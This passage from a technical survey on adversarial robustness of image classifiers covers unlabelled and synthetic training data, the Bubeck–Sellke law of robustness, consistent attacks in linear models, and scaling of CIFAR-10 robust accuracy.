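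In the Gaussian model, the unlabelled inputs reveal the direction of θ because they vary most along it. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 6, the variance is 10,036 in that direction and 36 in every other. One labelled example then determines which end belongs to which class. Zhai and colleagues proved that this method is robust to changes of up to ½ per coordinate with one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) has a stronger result for a similar setting, that the number of unlabelled examples needed is within a constant factor of the number of labelled ones that would otherwise be needed. Robustness therefore still requires more examples in total, but the additional ones don't need labels.

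Experiments on images support this. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used self-training. They trained a classifier on labelled images, used it to guess labels for unlabelled ones, and then trained a second classifier on both sets. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy more than 5 percentage points above the previous best. On SVHN, adding unlabelled images raised it by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from adding the same images with their labels.

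The extra images must resemble the original ones. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier team got worse results with 500,000 additional images than with 200,000. The paper's explanation is that the more images researchers extract from a large web collection, the less likely those images are to belong to a CIFAR-10 class. In the paper's own tests, however, the same increase raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points.

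### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

More examples can also make robustness harder to achieve if a network memorises their labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit n training labels better than the noise in the labels should allow. If 10% of the labels are random mistakes, for instance, a function that reproduces every label has memorised those mistakes. They proved that such a function, chosen from a family with p adjustable parameters, has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

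√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits the noise. In other words, its score must be at least this steep somewhere, for inputs of length about 1. Keeping L at a fixed size therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, whereas n parameters are normally enough just to fit the labels.

The argument is short if the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L can't equal 1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share unless L is large, so at least one of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). About half of the examples have each label, so the chance that the function fits all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit the data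 only if p is at least about nd/L².

A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are also enough. It places a smooth bump at each training point, with a height equal to that point's label. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so 1,000 points in 100 dimensions take 101,000 numbers. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that the bumps don't need to be steep.

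The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without it, the family might include a simple smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The parameters have a limited size. Bubeck and Sellke proved that the law can fail without this condition for networks with three or more layers.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. The mixture can have many separate clusters, but far fewer than the number of examples.

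Several papers have examined the third assumption. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. Unlike the original limit, this one has no factor of d, so it does not imply that smooth fitting needs d times as many parameters. They also proved a limit of order n^(1/d) for functions of any size. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is no real restriction. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) points out that the isoperimetry condition excludes some standard distributions, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates, which take extreme values more often than Gaussian ones. It recovers the original limit for a broader class of distributions under an extra condition on the family of functions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites another extension, from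 squared error to the losses commonly used for classifiers.

A more basic objection is that the Lipschitz constant measures only how steep a function is at its steepest point. A classifier can be very steep in a few places and still have its boundary far from most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law therefore places no limit on ρ_adv, the average distance to the boundary.

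Bubeck and Sellke also speculatively compared their result with real networks. For MNIST, they replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives between one and ten million parameters. In published experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robust networks had at the time, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images would give only 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. They argue that the size of the clusters matters as well as their dimension, but the prediction still depends on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured well.

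A network can avoid the requirement by not memorising noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once its error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The role of noise also resolves the apparent conflict with Schmidt and colleagues, who found that more data helps. Extra examples give a learner more information about the true pattern, but also more noise to memorise.

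### When examples and dimensions grow together

Robust accuracy may rise with more data because the classifier better resists perturbations that should not change its answer, or because it makes fewer mistakes on clean inputs. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases with exact formulas for linear classifiers. They let the number of training examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. The inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution and have a typical length of 1, and a flat boundary through the centre of the distribution determines the true labels.

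They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score, and therefore the true label, exactly as it was. It must run parallel to the true boundary. If φ is the angle between the learned and the true weight vectors, a Euclidean attack of length ε that has to be consistent moves an input only ε sin φ towards the learned boundary, whereas an unrestricted one moves it the full ε. The share of inputs on which a consistent attack can change the classifier's answer is

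2Φ(ε√d·sin φ) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. With an angle of 60 degrees and ε = 1/√d, this is 61%. An unrestricted attack of the same length works on 68%.

For a perfect classifier, the angle φ is zero, so no consistent attack exists. An unrestricted attack still changes the classifier's answer for 68% of inputs, but each time it also changes the true label. More examples per dimension reduce the angle but don't move inputs away from the true boundary, so the consistent error falls faster than the usual robust error. In this model, the angle never reaches zero with a finite number of examples per dimension, even for the best possible learning method.

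The definition is strict because an attack can change the true score without changing the true label. The share of label-preserving failures therefore lies between the consistent error and the usual robust error.

Vilucchio and colleagues report more errors under ℓ2 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks. Most of this difference comes from how they set the limits. The ℓ2 attack can change an input by a total length of ε̃/√d, and the ℓ∞ attack can change each coordinate by ε̃/d, with the same constant ε̃. The ℓ2 limit therefore allows every change that the ℓ∞ limit allows. For weights that look Gaussian, the ℓ∞ attack moves an input 0.8 times as far towards the boundary as the ℓ2 attack does.

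The effect of overparameterization depends mainly on the type of error measured, rather than on the norm. In this part of the paper, d hidden numbers determine the true label, and the classifier receives p noisy features of them. The classifier is overparameterized when p is larger than d. As the number of features per training example rose over a moderate range, the consistent error fell. The usual robust error stayed about the same or rose slightly, as did the consistent boundary error, which counts only inputs the classifier got right before the attack. A small neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends.

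With extremely many features, the consistent trends reverse, so the consistent error rises and the boundary error falls. Vilucchio and colleagues proved this only for ℓ2 attacks. The learned rule then has almost no correlation with the true one, so the classifier makes more mistakes on clean inputs and an attack has fewer correct answers to change. This means the lower boundary error is not a real gain in robustness. More training data reduced all three errors at every level of overparameterization they tested, but no single level was best for every amount of data.

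### Robust accuracy on larger training sets

CIFAR-10 has the longest record of robust accuracy at different training-set sizes. The results below are for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Training images | Robust accuracy | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 original images | 47% | 2018 |
| Originals and 500,000 unlabelled images | 58.4% | 2020 |
| Up to 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% | 2023 |
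| About 300 million different synthetic images | 73.7% | 2024 |

The first tenfold increase in training examples came with a gain of about 11 points. The next hundredfold increase came with a gain of about 6 points per tenfold, and the latest increase, about sixfold, came with 3 points. Network designs, training methods and test attacks also changed, so the table can't isolate the effect of data.

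The formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their networks isolate it better. One of them predicts the loss, a combined measure of errors on clean and altered images, as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants. The data term B/D^β shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in D, so each increase removes less than the one before. The floor E remains however large N and D become.

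Image quality affects both B and E. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when synthetic images are statistically closer to real ones. For one of their best generators, with an FID of 1.76, they estimated that the loss could never fall below 0.56. With perfect images, they predicted a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training. By this estimate, even an unlimited supply of that generator's images would leave a higher loss than a limited supply of perfect ones. A larger dataset also helped less when the images were poor. When computing power increased a hundredfold, the best dataset size grew about 3.5 times for the worst generator and about 7 times for the better one.

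*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports a similar pattern for certified robustness, which comes with a mathematical guarantee: each doubling of the training set improves certified accuracy by less than the one before. Training for longer on the same images was no substitute for new images, because the gains levelled off. In models trained the ordinary way, Zimmerli and colleagues found only a weak link between more data and robustness, mostly robustness to visible distortions.

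Returns on CIFAR-10 are therefore diminishing but have not reached zero. The best result in the 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues was still the 73.7% from 2024, well below the predicted plateau near 90%.

The success of synthetic images also makes it less clear that CIFAR-10 was simply too small. In the Gaussian model, a learner could estimate θ from 16 examples and generate a million more from the estimate, but the new examples would add no information about θ. Similarly, if an image generator learned only from the original 50,000 photographs, its images can't contain new facts about the world. Yet a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%. Either the generator's design supplies useful assumptions about images, or earlier training methods failed to use all the information in the original photographs. Some synthetic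 datasets do bring in outside information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes one that used a model trained on 940 million images to select which synthetic images to keep.
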